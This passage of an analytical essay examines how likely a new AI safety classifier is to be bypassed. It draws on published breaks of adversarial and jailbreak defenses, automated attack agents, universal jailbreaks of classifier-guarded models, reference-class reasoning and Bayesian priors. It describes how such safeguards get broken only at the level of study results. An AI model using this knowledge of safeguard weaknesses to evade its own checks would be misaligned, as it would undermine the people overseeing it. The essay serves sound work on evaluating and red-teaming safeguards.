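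He also said he skips the many image defenses that add a trick to adversarial training, because he believes most of them are probably sound. He prefers to attack defenses that look "weird," which he expects to fail, and he admits that this "artificially inflates the attack success rates."

The size of this bias depends on what counts as a break. The defenses Carlini skips mostly perform as claimed, but their accuracy under attack is usually only 50% to 70%. He points out that an attacker who tries four times against a 70% accurate model will probably succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. His choice of targets therefore exaggerates how many defenses fail to perform as claimed much more than it exaggerates how many a persistent attacker could bypass.

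According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues, academics don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to show a new kind of failure that affects many defenses at once. A researcher who breaks one defense may therefore never write it up, and one who tries and fails has even less to publish.

Researchers can publish a single break by proposing a replacement in the same paper, as Derya and Sunar did after breaking JBShield. Those who plan to do so have an interest in the old defense failing and the new one holding. If JBShield had survived, the case for a replacement would have been much weaker and the paper might not exist, though that incentive doesn't make the results wrong.

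### How a 60% break rate can look like 95%

Suppose researchers publish 100 defenses, of which 60 are breakable and 40 are robust. Attackers are good at spotting weak defenses, so they try 24 of the breakable ones (40%) but only 4 of the robust ones (10%). All 24 attacks on breakable defenses succeed, and the attackers publish every success. They publish only 30% of the 4 failed attacks, or 1.2 on average. The published break rate is then about 95% (24 out of 25.2), although the true rate is 60%.

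In terms of odds, each bias multiplies the true figure:

$$\frac{\text{recorded breaks}}{\text{recorded survivors}} = \frac{60}{40} \times \frac{0.4}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{0.3} = 20.$$

The first fraction is the true odds. The second is the attackers' preference for weak targets, and the third is how much more likely a successful attack is to be published than a failed one. The choice of targets alone would raise the recorded break rate to 86%, and the unpublished failures raise it to 95%.

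The true rate is also hard to infer from a record like this. If 90 of the 100 defenses were breakable, the same habits would produce 36 breaks and 0.3 survivors on average, a break rate of 99%. A reader who sees two dozen breaks and one survivor can't easily tell whether 60% or 90% of defenses are breakable, because either rate could produce a similar record.

The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Carlini's interview supports the direction of the second percentage but gives no figure. To measure the third, researchers would need to know how many failed attacks went unpublished, which is hard to find out.

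### Breaks that never reach the record

Other biases make defenses look stronger than they are. The simplest mistake is to treat every unbroken defense as robust. In the example, nobody attacks 72 of the 100 defenses, and half of those 72 are breakable. Dividing the 24 known breaks by all 100 defenses gives a break rate of 24%, which is further from the true rate than 95% is.

Attackers also fail against some breakable defenses. Carlini says that his first or second idea usually works on an image classifier, and that if his best five or ten ideas fail, he usually can't think of another. Suppose the attackers in the example broke only half of the 24 breakable defenses they tried. There would be 12 breaks and 16 failed attacks. About 5 of the failures would be published, so the recorded break rate would be 71%. This is closer to the truth, but only because two errors partly cancel.

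Attackers may also avoid the weakest defenses because breaking them impresses nobody. Carlini writes that he doesn't worry about the many defenses posted online that have obvious flaws and never get into a conference. Nasr and colleagues describe their twelve targets as well known. If prominent defenses are better than obscure ones, a record based on the prominent ones understates how often defenses in general can be broken.

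The largest gap in the published record probably concerns commercial products, because security researchers handle flaws in products differently from flaws in papers. In his 2024 essay, Carlini says he favors publishing immediately when nobody can fix the flaw, but gives the owner time when a fix is possible. In the early 2010s, he found at least a hundred vulnerabilities in web applications and reported them to the developers, usually without publishing anything. He kept quiet for four years about a serious flaw in his university's enrollment system, and thinks the essay was the first time he had mentioned it publicly. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it before publishing.

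These habits are sensible, but because of them a broken academic defense enters the public record quickly, while a broken product may enter it late or never. Companies can also fix a bypass without announcing it, participants in OpenAI's bounties sign nondisclosure agreements, and criminals have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. Comparing public records will therefore tend to make commercial safeguards look stronger relative to academic defenses than they are.

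### How the main studies chose their targets

These biases affect a general list of broken defenses more than they affect a study that picks its targets by a fixed rule and reports every result. The table compares four of the main studies.

| Study | How it chose its targets | What its break rate can support |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | All defenses at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | A base rate for similar papers |
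| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | One defense per idea, from three leading conferences | A base rate that is probably too high |
| Croce and Hein (2020) | Recent conference papers whose models they could obtain or retrain | A base rate for overstated accuracy |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | Twelve defenses that cover a wide range of techniques | Evidence that breaks are possible, but no base rate |

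Athalye and colleagues came closest to a census. They took every paper that met their conditions, so they could not favor the ones that looked weak. The main selection came from the conditions themselves, which excluded three papers.

The study broke six or seven of nine defenses, which is 67% or 78%. Including the other three lowers the rate to between 50% and 67% (6 to 8 of 12), if the two with proofs count as survivors and the one that claimed only black-box security may or may not be breakable. The lower range suits a question about all the defenses at that conference, and the higher one suits a question about a defense without a proof. Both ranges come from a few papers about images in a single year.

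Tramèr and colleagues removed one source of bias by reporting all their results, but they didn't choose the defenses at random. Carlini, a co-author, describes the thirteen defenses in his 2020 essay as ones that "looked interesting." In the paper, they give a reason for each choice, and some of the reasons were grounds to expect the defense to fail. One defense deliberately made gradients useless, which earlier researchers had called a fundamental flaw, and another relied on what Tramèr and colleagues call a common misconception about adversarial examples.

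Testing only one defense per idea also affects the break rate. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training, and most probably perform about as claimed. A study that includes only one or two of them will report a higher break rate than one that includes them all. The first rate measures how often ideas fail, not how often papers fail, and may be more useful to someone assessing a new idea.

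All thirteen defenses turned out weaker than claimed. If only 60% of defenses were weaker than claimed and the researchers had chosen at random, the chance of picking thirteen such defenses would be about 0.1%. If they preferred weak targets as strongly as the attackers in the example, the chance would be about 13%. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a 60% rate if the researchers chose at random than if they preferred weak targets.

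Croce and Hein avoided most of this problem by running the same attacks on every defense whose code or model they could get. Availability has less to do with how weak a defense looks.

Nasr and colleagues state that they aimed to show that current tests give misleading results, not to evaluate defenses in full or compare them. Choosing varied defenses suits that aim, because a dozen failures across four families show that the problem isn't limited to one technique. But the twelve aren't a random sample of all defenses, so they are a poor basis for estimating a base rate. Leaving out agents whose plans are fixed in advance was a reasonable way to avoid wasted work, but it also excluded defenses that were likely to survive. Breaking twelve out of twelve therefore doesn't imply a 100% break rate for language-model defenses.

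### Whether machines can test every defense

If a machine could attack every published defense and report every result, researchers' preferences would not decide which ones enter the record. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated." *AutoAdvExBench* tests how well AI agents can now carry out such attacks on their own.

Building the test set already involved a lot of selection. From 1,652 possible defense papers, Carlini, Rando and colleagues kept 211 that definitely proposed a defense, had code available and differed enough from one another. They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They took 51 implementations from those 46 papers and added 24 versions of known defenses that Google had rewritten as simple exercises for a course.

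Each agent received a defense's code and 1,000 pictures to alter within a set limit. An attack counted as successful if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures. This threshold is fairly lenient toward defenses. Mądry's adversarially trained model, whose accuracy drops from 87% to 44% under attack, would narrowly count as unbroken.

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best agent on real code broke 11 of the 51 implementations, or about 21%. Another agent broke 75% of the exercises but only a small share of the real defenses. In the July version, their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises.

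The other 63% of real defenses are not necessarily robust. In the March tests, the best agent couldn't get 20 of the 51 implementations into a form it could attack, so those failures are not evidence of how strong the defenses are. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Among the other 35, the best agent's success rate was 31%. Agents that can't run old code introduce a new selection effect, which favors defenses with outdated software.

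The successes are also less certain than those in a dedicated study. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses, so breaking an implementation doesn't prove that the method itself is broken. With that caveat, the 37% is best read as a rough minimum for the share of these defenses that can be broken.

The March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so money is not the obstacle. Even at the higher price, testing all 211 defenses would have cost less than $800 if the code had worked.

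Agents have probably improved a lot since those tests. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods in jailbreak and prompt-injection tests. The paper argues that every evaluation of a defense should include at least this kind of automated research. If conferences required it and published the failed attacks along with the successful ones, new defenses would enter the record whether or not they looked weird.

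Such a rule would remove much of the bias in which defenses get attacked and which results get published. The record would still lack defenses that designers abandoned or whose code no longer runs, and a better attacker might still succeed where an automated attack failed. Most commercial safeguards would also be missing, because outsiders don't have the code. Only the companies could run the same tests on them, and the results would help estimate a base rate only if the companies also published the bypasses they found.

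## Which past cases resemble a new safeguard

A classifier safeguard for a developer's next model might be a machine-learning defense, a text-screening detector, part of a layered commercial product, and the successor to something the same company built last year. Each description puts it in a different group of past cases, and attackers have broken a larger share of some groups than of others. Anyone who wants a base rate has to choose a group first, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

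### Why the choice can't be avoided

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Everything has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. In one of his examples, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they don't settle whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go, because neither measures how English people with tuberculosis do there.

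Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. For Smith, that means English people with consumption who moved to Madeira, if enough of them did. But each detail added to match Smith more closely leaves fewer people in the class, and a class that matches him in every detail contains only him. Reichenbach's rule sets no minimum number of cases.

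Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. If probabilities are physical tendencies, someone still has to specify what kind of situation has the tendency, and if they measure how strongly evidence supports a claim, someone has to specify the evidence. A person who accepts any consistent set of beliefs can avoid the problem, but then the theory can't help anyone decide what to believe. Hájek concludes that conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, is the basic notion.

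*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence, or degree of belief, doesn't settle which facts about the world should constrain it.

The statement "this safeguard has a 95% chance of being bypassable" is incomplete unless the speaker says which class of past cases the figure is based on. A pessimist who says 95% and an optimist who says 50% may both be reporting correct figures, the first for published defenses and the second for commercial systems. If so, they disagree about which class the new safeguard belongs to, and counting the cases in either class more carefully won't settle that.

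### The case for looking outward

Psychologists have found that people tend to become overconfident when they study a new case closely and ignore past ones, so doing this with a new safeguard is a risky way to avoid the awkward choice of a class. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that forecasters pay too much attention to the details of a case and too little to how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* calls focusing on the details the inside view and looking at similar cases the outside view. It illustrates them with a team designing an academic curriculum, an example from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

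Kahneman had been on such a team. Its members predicted that they would finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they made their predictions, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic estimate.

Bent Flyvbjerg applied the same idea to construction. In a 2002 study, he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten had cost more than planned, and actual costs averaged 28% above estimates across all the projects. A planner who uses his method finds similar past projects, looks at how far they overran, and adds a corresponding amount to the new budget, without needing to know what will go wrong.

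Safeguard designers are in much the same position as the curriculum team, because they can explain why their design should work but not how an attacker will get around it. Attackers can also wrongly expect a defense to hold. Tramèr and colleagues expected this of one of the image defenses they later broke.

### Choosing a class that suits the conclusion

The outside view's success in these settings doesn't extend to every method people call by that name. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists eight things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and recommends that people drop the term and name the method they are using. A reviewer of his essay thought this went too far, since a concept can be useful even if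 people misuse it.

His advice applies to safeguards. Someone who says that "on the outside view" a new classifier will fail might be counting broken defenses, extrapolating from AISI's record, or trusting Matt Fredrikson's opinion of guardrails. These are different kinds of evidence, and only the first two can supply a base rate.

Real reference classes can also mislead if people choose them to fit a conclusion. A contributor to *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complains that people search selectively for a class that supports their side. A company and its critic can both claim to be following the evidence when the company compares its safeguard with the few commercial systems that held and the critic compares it with a long list of broken image defenses.

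Kokotajlo credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing out that many supposed reference classes are only analogies, because a real reference class needs more cases and a closer resemblance. One check is whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. A new railway fits with past railways by this test, but a classifier that screens chemistry questions differs from detectors for handwritten digits and small color pictures more than those detectors differ from each other. The record of those detectors is therefore an analogy here. It can still show what tends to go wrong, but its percentages don't transfer directly.

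### Four candidate classes

The table compares four classes of past cases that might resemble a new classifier safeguard. "Broken" means something different in each row because the studies used different thresholds.

| Class | Size | Rough share broken | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All published defenses | Up to 1,652 papers, few of which have faced a dedicated attack | 67% to 78%, from nine defenses at one conference | It leaves the least room for picking convenient cases | Most are image defenses, attacked with white-box access |
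| Defenses their designers tested adaptively | About a dozen with a thorough re-test | Nearly all were weaker than claimed | Companies also test their safeguards this way | Many of the designers' attacks were weak, and some defenses kept part of their strength |
| Detectors for language models | Five | All five, with 47% to 94% of attacks succeeding | They do a similar job, using a trained model to recognize dangerous text | They are mostly small models, and the attackers saw scores or parameters |
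| Frontier models guarded by classifiers | Seven versions, all from Anthropic | Four of seven had a known universal jailbreak | They are closest in purpose, budget and attacker access | They share a developer and many parts, and the other three may yet break |

The third row combines the JBShield detector with the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the filters are built the same way, so the five defenses are closer to three independent cases. People also beat these filters in the human contest, with 123 successful injections against even the strictest setting, so the results are more impressive for their consistency than for their number.

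The last row counts the prototype, the public demo, the four designs in Anthropic's later paper and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Small decisions about what to count change the result a lot. The demo probably used nearly the same design as the first of the later four, and merging them gives three of six. Leaving out the prototype, which refused too many requests to be a viable product, gives four of six. If AISI's early attack on Fable 5 counts as universal, the result is five of seven.

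Reichenbach's advice points to this last class, but its statistics are hardly reliable. Even if the seven versions were independent, four breaks would be compatible with a true break rate from about 18% to 90%. The range for the nine conference defenses is not much narrower, at roughly 40% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger, because both ranges are calculated as if the cases were random draws from a class that includes the new safeguard.

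Still, the figure in every row is at least one half on almost any way of counting. The choice of class affects how high the prior should be more than whether it should be high. To justify a prior of 20%, an optimist would need a class that isn't in the table, such as designs that limit what a system can do regardless of what it reads, and would have to show that the new safeguard belongs to that class.

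A pessimist could choose a wider class than any of these. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken defenses in other areas of machine-learning security, including methods meant to stop attackers from corrupting training data, make a model forget dangerous material, or prevent outsiders from working out whose data a model learned from. This makes it less likely that the failures are peculiar to images or chatbots. But these defenses have different purposes, and a list of examples can't provide a base rate without the total number of defenses.

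### Sixty-nine ciphers under attack

Unlike AI researchers, cryptographers have a large set of designs that many people attacked under the same rules. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted 69 proposals for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The designs were public, and rival teams had strong reasons to attack them. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who co-wrote several of the submissions and has often criticized NIST's process, counted the failures in *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023).

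| Group of submissions | Share broken by late 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 69 in the first round | 48% |
| Those still unbroken when the first round ended | 25% |
| Those NIST selected for the second round | 36% |

Almost half of the designs failed within six years, even though experts in a mature field had produced them knowing that other experts would attack them. It would have been reasonable to give a new design about a 50% chance of failing in that time, and a designer's reputation would not have justified a much lower estimate.

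The figures also imply that attackers broke 21 of the 69 submissions (30%) in the first round, which lasted about 13 months. Over nearly five more years, they broke 12 of the remaining 48 (25%), or roughly 6% a year. A submission that had survived the first round was thus much less likely to fail in any later year than a new one had been in its first.

Some of that decline may be due to neglect, because people had less reason to attack a submission once NIST had dropped it. This could explain why the submissions NIST selected did worse than the survivors as a whole, which would be odd if NIST had simply picked the safest. NIST also valued speed and compactness, though, and leaner designs may have smaller security margins, which could also explain the difference. If neglect is the main reason, how long a design has survived matters less than how hard people attacked it in that time, and the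 age of a defense that nobody has attacked since publication is no evidence that it is secure.

A design can withstand sustained attack and still have a fatal flaw. The encryption scheme SIKE survived three rounds of evaluation by NIST, which kept it for a fourth. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

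The analogy between ciphers and AI safeguards is limited, partly because safeguards change more often. A cipher stays the same unless its designers publish a new version, so evidence about it accumulates. Developers retrain classifiers often, and Anthropic's later paper alone describes four designs. A year of resisting attacks may therefore be evidence about a version that nobody uses anymore. Repairs can remove weaknesses but also add new ones, and the repaired version has not yet faced a year of attacks.

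Cryptographers can make an attack require vastly more computing by choosing larger keys, as long as the underlying mathematical problem is hard. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this kind of hardness from that of a defense that takes only a few days of computing to break. Larger classifiers were more robust in Anthropic's tests, but nobody has shown that the effort needed to bypass them grows with size in anything like the same way.

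The meaning of "broken" differs too. A cryptographer may call a scheme broken if an attack takes less computation than its designers claimed, even if the attack is impractical. By a similarly strict standard, AutoAttack broke 48 of 49 image defenses without adapting to any of them. Under these standards, about half of the ciphers and nearly all of the image defenses were broken, which suggests that 50% is too low a prior probability that a defense relying on machine learning will be broken.

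Nasr and colleagues think research on language-model defenses should become more like computer security, where experts design attacks by hand for a particular target. This recommendation is about testing and doesn't imply that the two fields have similar break rates. Following it would make a safeguard's survival more informative, because withstanding years of expert attack is a much harder test than passing a benchmark.

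### Whether a difference predicted survival

A developer who says that its safeguard differs from the ones that failed is proposing a narrower reference class. We can test this claim by checking whether past safeguards with the distinguishing feature survived more often than those without it. If they did, the feature justifies a lower prior probability of failure. If they failed about as often, the new safeguard should stay in the wider class.

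Two popular features, adaptive testing by the designers and combining several models, didn't predict survival among the thirteen image defenses from 2020. A third, a near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark, may even be a bad sign, since Nasr and colleagues write that defenses supported by little other evidence are often among the easiest to break.

The value of a wide safety margin is harder to judge. Anthropic's strict prototype held and its more permissive demo didn't, as one would expect if the margin matters. But among the four later designs, the one that refused the most traffic had the most known universal jailbreaks. This shows that refusal rate alone is a poor predictor of whether a safeguard will hold, though it doesn't show that margins are useless, because the designs differed in other ways and received different numbers of attempts.

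Adversarial training does better. Of the nine defenses from 2018, the two that held both used it. If only those two had used it and survival were a matter of luck, the chance that they would be the two survivors is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{9}{2}} = \frac{1}{36},$$

or about 3%. But the designers of thermometer encoding had also trained a model against generated attacks, and that defense failed. Counting it as a third case with the feature raises the chance to 3 in 36, or about 8%. Anyone who redefines the feature as "adversarial training against a strong attack" gets back to 3%, but only by using a distinction that became clear after the results were in. With nine defenses and dozens of possible features, some feature will separate the survivors from the rest by accident.

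Mądry's model later held up well against AutoAttack too, which makes the pattern more convincing. But his method generates new attacks throughout training, so a developer can't claim the same advantage just because its training data contains many known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained on examples of attacks and still failed.

Some features have too few past cases to run the test. For example, there is almost no public record of how safeguards with rapid repair or account bans fared against determined attackers, compared with similar safeguards without those features. A new feature can't have a track record, but its developer can still argue from how it works. Certified image defenses didn't need a track record because they came with proofs. The argument for rapid repair is less conclusive, so it should change the prior less, and mainly for questions about how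 long a bypass remains useful.

### Forecasts made before the tests

Features that explain a result are easier to identify after the result is known. Before a red-team campaign starts, people who favor different reference classes could each publish a probability that the testers will find a bypass. They would have to agree on what counts as a bypass, who judges that, and how much access and time the testers get. Otherwise they could argue about the outcome, as people did over Fable 5.

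Anthropic's prediction about Fable 5 doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can score a forecast that has no deadline or probability.

Ten forecasts would be enough to distinguish between very different views. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten safeguards a 95% chance of failing its test, and another gives each a 50% chance. If the testers break nine, that result was about 32 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If they break six, it was more than 200 times as likely under the second. Distinguishing between forecasts of 95% and 80% would take many more cases, since even ten breaks out of ten would be less than six times as likely at 95% as at 80%.

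These numbers assume that testers find every bypass. If they find only 60%, a pessimist who thinks 95% of safeguards can be bypassed should expect testers to break 57%, and someone who thinks 50% can be bypassed should expect 30%. If testers then broke six safeguards out of ten, the result would favor the pessimist by only about seven to one. Weak tests make it harder to learn which reference class was right, as well as whether a particular safeguard is sound.

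Forecasts on many safeguards would also show which features matter, because forecasters who relied on the right features would score better. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing comparison cases when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. Companies release only a few heavily guarded models a year, but researchers publish many defenses. Forecasters could start with the published defenses, if someone attacks every defense on a list fixed in advance and reports the failed attacks too.

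## Turning a record of breaks into a probability

The obvious way to turn a reference class's count of breaks into a probability is to divide it by the number of defenses, so seven broken out of nine gives 78%. But this gives 100% for the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, and a reader who starts at 100% will stay there whatever the test results are.

An estimate for a real product needs one definition of a bypass throughout, such as the eight-answer rule in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The examples below use counts from studies with different definitions, so they only illustrate the methods.

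### From a count to a starting probability

Let p be the share of safeguards in the class that have a bypass. If nothing sets the new safeguard apart from the others, p is also the probability that it has one. Nobody knows p, so a Bayesian statistician spreads probability over its possible values and then updates on the record. A common starting point, Beta(1,1), treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k breaks in n cases, the average value of p is

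$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary defense that broke and one imaginary defense that held to the record. Seven breaks in nine cases then give a probability of 8/11, or 0.73, and twelve in twelve give 13/14, or 0.93.

So short a record leaves p itself very uncertain, but for a yes-or-no claim about one new safeguard, only the average matters.

Beta(1,1) is a convention, and other priors are just as reasonable. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), adds half an imaginary break and half an imaginary survivor, which gives 0.96 for twelve breaks out of twelve. Moving from 0.93 to 0.96 nearly doubles the odds of a break, from 13 to 1 to 25 to 1, and the evidence from any later test multiplies those odds. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that standard priors like these two add unjustified assumptions,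 which can distort the conclusion when a record contains almost no failures. The same problem arises when a record contains no survivors.

The formula also treats every unbroken case as sound, although testers may have missed a bypass. If a campaign had probability d of finding a bypass that existed, its clean result should contribute a factor of 1 − dp to the calculation instead of 1 − p. Four of Anthropic's seven classifier-guarded versions have known universal jailbreaks, so the simple formula gives 5/9, or 56%. If the campaigns against the other three each had a 60% chance of finding a bypass that existed, the estimate rises to 75%. Selective publication usually has the opposite effect, inflating the share of breaks in the record.

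### Cases that fail together

Twelve failures are weaker evidence than they seem if the defenses failed for related reasons. A rough correction replaces the number of cases with an effective number,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r},$$

where r is the correlation between outcomes. At r = 0 the cases are independent, and at r = 1 they are copies of one another. With r = 0.3, the twelve defenses count as about 2.8, and the starting probability falls from 93% to 79%. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand broken defenses with the same correlation would count as just over three and give 81%.

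Nobody has measured r for AI defenses, and 0.3 may be too high. Counting the twelve as six or seven separate ideas corresponds to a correlation of 0.07 to 0.09. The twelve also belong to four families, with an average of three members each. If the correlation of 0.3 exists only within families, the n in the denominator becomes 3, the effective number is 7.5, and the starting probability is 89%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the same correction for test prompts written from shared templates. She calls it a first-order heuristic because statisticians derived it for the variance of an average, not for a formula like the one above. A beta-binomial model, which builds the correlation into the probabilities, is sounder but takes more work.

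Some dependence between past cases is a reason to trust the record. If the twelve defenses all failed because trained models handle unfamiliar attacks badly, and the new safeguard is also a trained model, that shared cause makes their failures relevant to it. The Beta(1,1) prior already allows for this dependence, since it implies a correlation of one third between any two cases in the class. The correction should therefore cover only causes that the old cases share with each other but not with the new one, such as several filters being built on the same small language model.

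### Cases that only partly resemble the new one

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they want to reuse data from earlier clinical trials whose patients or treatments were slightly different. One solution is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, it raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the old data have no influence, and at 1 they count as much as new data. With a weight of w, the average becomes

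$$\frac{wk+1}{wn+2}.$$

With a weight of w = 0.1, twelve breaks in twelve cases give a probability of 2.2/3.2, or 0.69. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), the effective number of old cases is roughly the weight times the actual number, so the record here counts as 1.2 cases.

As the weight shrinks, the estimate moves toward 50%, the mean of the Beta(1,1) prior. Even if an optimist convinces everyone that old defenses are irrelevant, that only supports an estimate of 50%. To start at 20%, he would need other evidence, such as a record of similar safeguards that survived or a good explanation of why this one should.

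A reader can give different sources different weights, an approach that *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes for clinical trials. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for the nine image defenses, 0.2 for the twelve language-model defenses and 0.5 for Anthropic's seven versions. The weighted record is then 5.1 breaks in 6.8 cases. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one break and one unbroken case to the record, gives a 69% probability of a break. With all 28 cases at full weight, the probability is 80%.

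A low weight reduces the error from using a different definition of "broken" but doesn't remove it. It is also easy to discount the same weakness twice. With both r = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the twelve defenses count as 0.28 of a case and the estimate drops to 56%. If the reason for both corrections is that the old filters used small models, one of the corrections should be dropped.

Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, studied methods that estimate the weight on old data from the data themselves. When old and new data conflict, the estimated weight goes to zero as the data accumulate, but when they agree, it never converges to 1, or full weight. A new safeguard has been through one or two campaigns at most, which is far too little data to estimate a weight from, so whoever sets the weight has to use judgment and should state the value they chose.

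Another option is to assign a probability to the record being relevant at all. *From priors to performance* describes a version of this, which mixes a prior based on old data with a vague one. A reader might think there is a 70% chance that the twelve defenses are a good guide, in which case she believes 93%, and a 30% chance that they are no guide, in which case she believes 50%. Her starting probability is

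$$0.7 \times 0.93 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.80.$$

If a campaign with 60% detection power then finds nothing, she should also lower her probability that the record is a good guide from 70% to about 60%, because a clean result is less likely if the record is a good guide than if it isn't.

### Learning from several classes at once

A hierarchical model lets each class have its own break rate but assumes that the rates are related. Reliability engineers have used this idea for decades. In *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, Kaplan (1983) applied Bayes' theorem twice, first to build a generic distribution of failure rates and then to adapt it to a specific machine. An engineer whose pump has rarely failed can use this method to learn from similar pumps at other plants without assuming they are identical.

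For safeguards, suppose the average break rate across several classes is μ, and let M express how alike the classes are. A class with k breaks in n cases then has an estimated rate of

$$\frac{k+M\mu}{n+M}.$$

If μ is 0.8, the estimate for a developer with no record of its own starts at 80%. For a developer with four known breaks in seven versions, it is 60% if M is 1, 67% if M is 5, and 74% if M is 20. The more alike the classes are, the more the estimate relies on everyone else's record rather than the developer's own.

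Three or four classes are too few to estimate M well, so M is a judgment, as the weight was. M and the weight are related, and *ANPP* (2024) cites work that derives a suggested weight for the power prior from the variance in a hierarchical model. One clear advantage of the hierarchical version is that a developer with a short record starts near the average for other safeguards rather than at an arbitrary 50%.

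Some shortcuts estimate the generic distribution from every machine, including the one under study, and then count that machine's record again in the second stage. This can make the estimate too favorable when that machine has a good record and the others have bad ones. The same error could favor a developer with a few clean campaigns in an industry full of breaks, so its results should count only once.

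### After a campaign finds nothing

Once the reader has a starting probability p, she can update it on the new safeguard's own test. If a campaign has detection power d and finds no bypass, the probability that one exists is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+1-p}.$$

The numerator is the chance that a bypass exists and the testers missed it. The 1 − p in the denominator is the chance that no bypass exists. The table applies the formula to several of the starting points above.

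| Record behind the starting probability | Start | After a clean campaign, d = 0.5 | After a clean campaign, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 breaks in 12 | 93% | 87% | 57% |
| 12 in 12, with correlation 0.3 | 79% | 65% | 27% |
| 7 in 9 | 73% | 57% | 21% |
| 12 in 12, with weight 0.1 | 69% | 52% | 18% |
| No record | 50% | 33% | 9% |

A reader who starts at 93% and sees an excellent campaign ends at the same probability as one who starts at 73% and sees a mediocre one. Small differences between high starting probabilities also grow after the update. A clean campaign with 90% detection power lowers 93% to 57%, but it lowers the 96% that the Jeffreys prior gave for the first row only to 71%.

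The formula assumes that testers never report a bypass in a sound safeguard. Kaur's version drops this assumption. If testers report a problem in a share q₁ of bad systems and q₀ of acceptable ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system is bad by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In her example, a clean result from a procedure that flags 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones cuts the odds to one-ninth of their earlier value. If the procedure instead flags 85% of acceptable systems, a clean result cuts the odds only to two-thirds. A high attack success rate therefore does not prove that a test can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

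Kaur also shows how strong a test must be to justify a decision. Suppose releasing a bad system would do ten times as much harm as delaying a good one. The developer should then release only if the odds that the system is bad are at most 1 to 10. If the probability that it is bad starts at 73%, a clean campaign would need a detection power of about 96% to bring the odds that low. If it starts at 93%, the campaign would need more than 99%. Hardly any campaign could claim that much power. The calculation applies only if a bypass alone would make the release unacceptable, and a developer with good monitoring might reasonably tolerate one.

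### Estimating detection power

The table treats d as known, but developers rarely have a figure for it. Kaur recommends a positive control, a system known to have the problem. The developer runs the same testing procedure on it and sees how often the testers find the problem. For a safeguard, this could be an older version with a known bypass, given to testers who don't know about the bypass. She writes that laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report the results.

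Anthropic's campaigns provide a crude substitute. Four of the versions it opened to the public or to bounty participants have known universal jailbreaks, and participants found them in three of those versions. The formula for breaks, applied to detections, gives a probability of (3+1)/(4+2), or 67%. This is probably too high, because those three jailbreaks are known only because participants found them, and the count omits any they missed in versions with no known universal jailbreak.

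Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. An independent trial means starting again with different people who don't know what the first group tried. If a campaign made 198,000 attempts, counting each one as a separate test would therefore understate the chance that they all missed a bypass.

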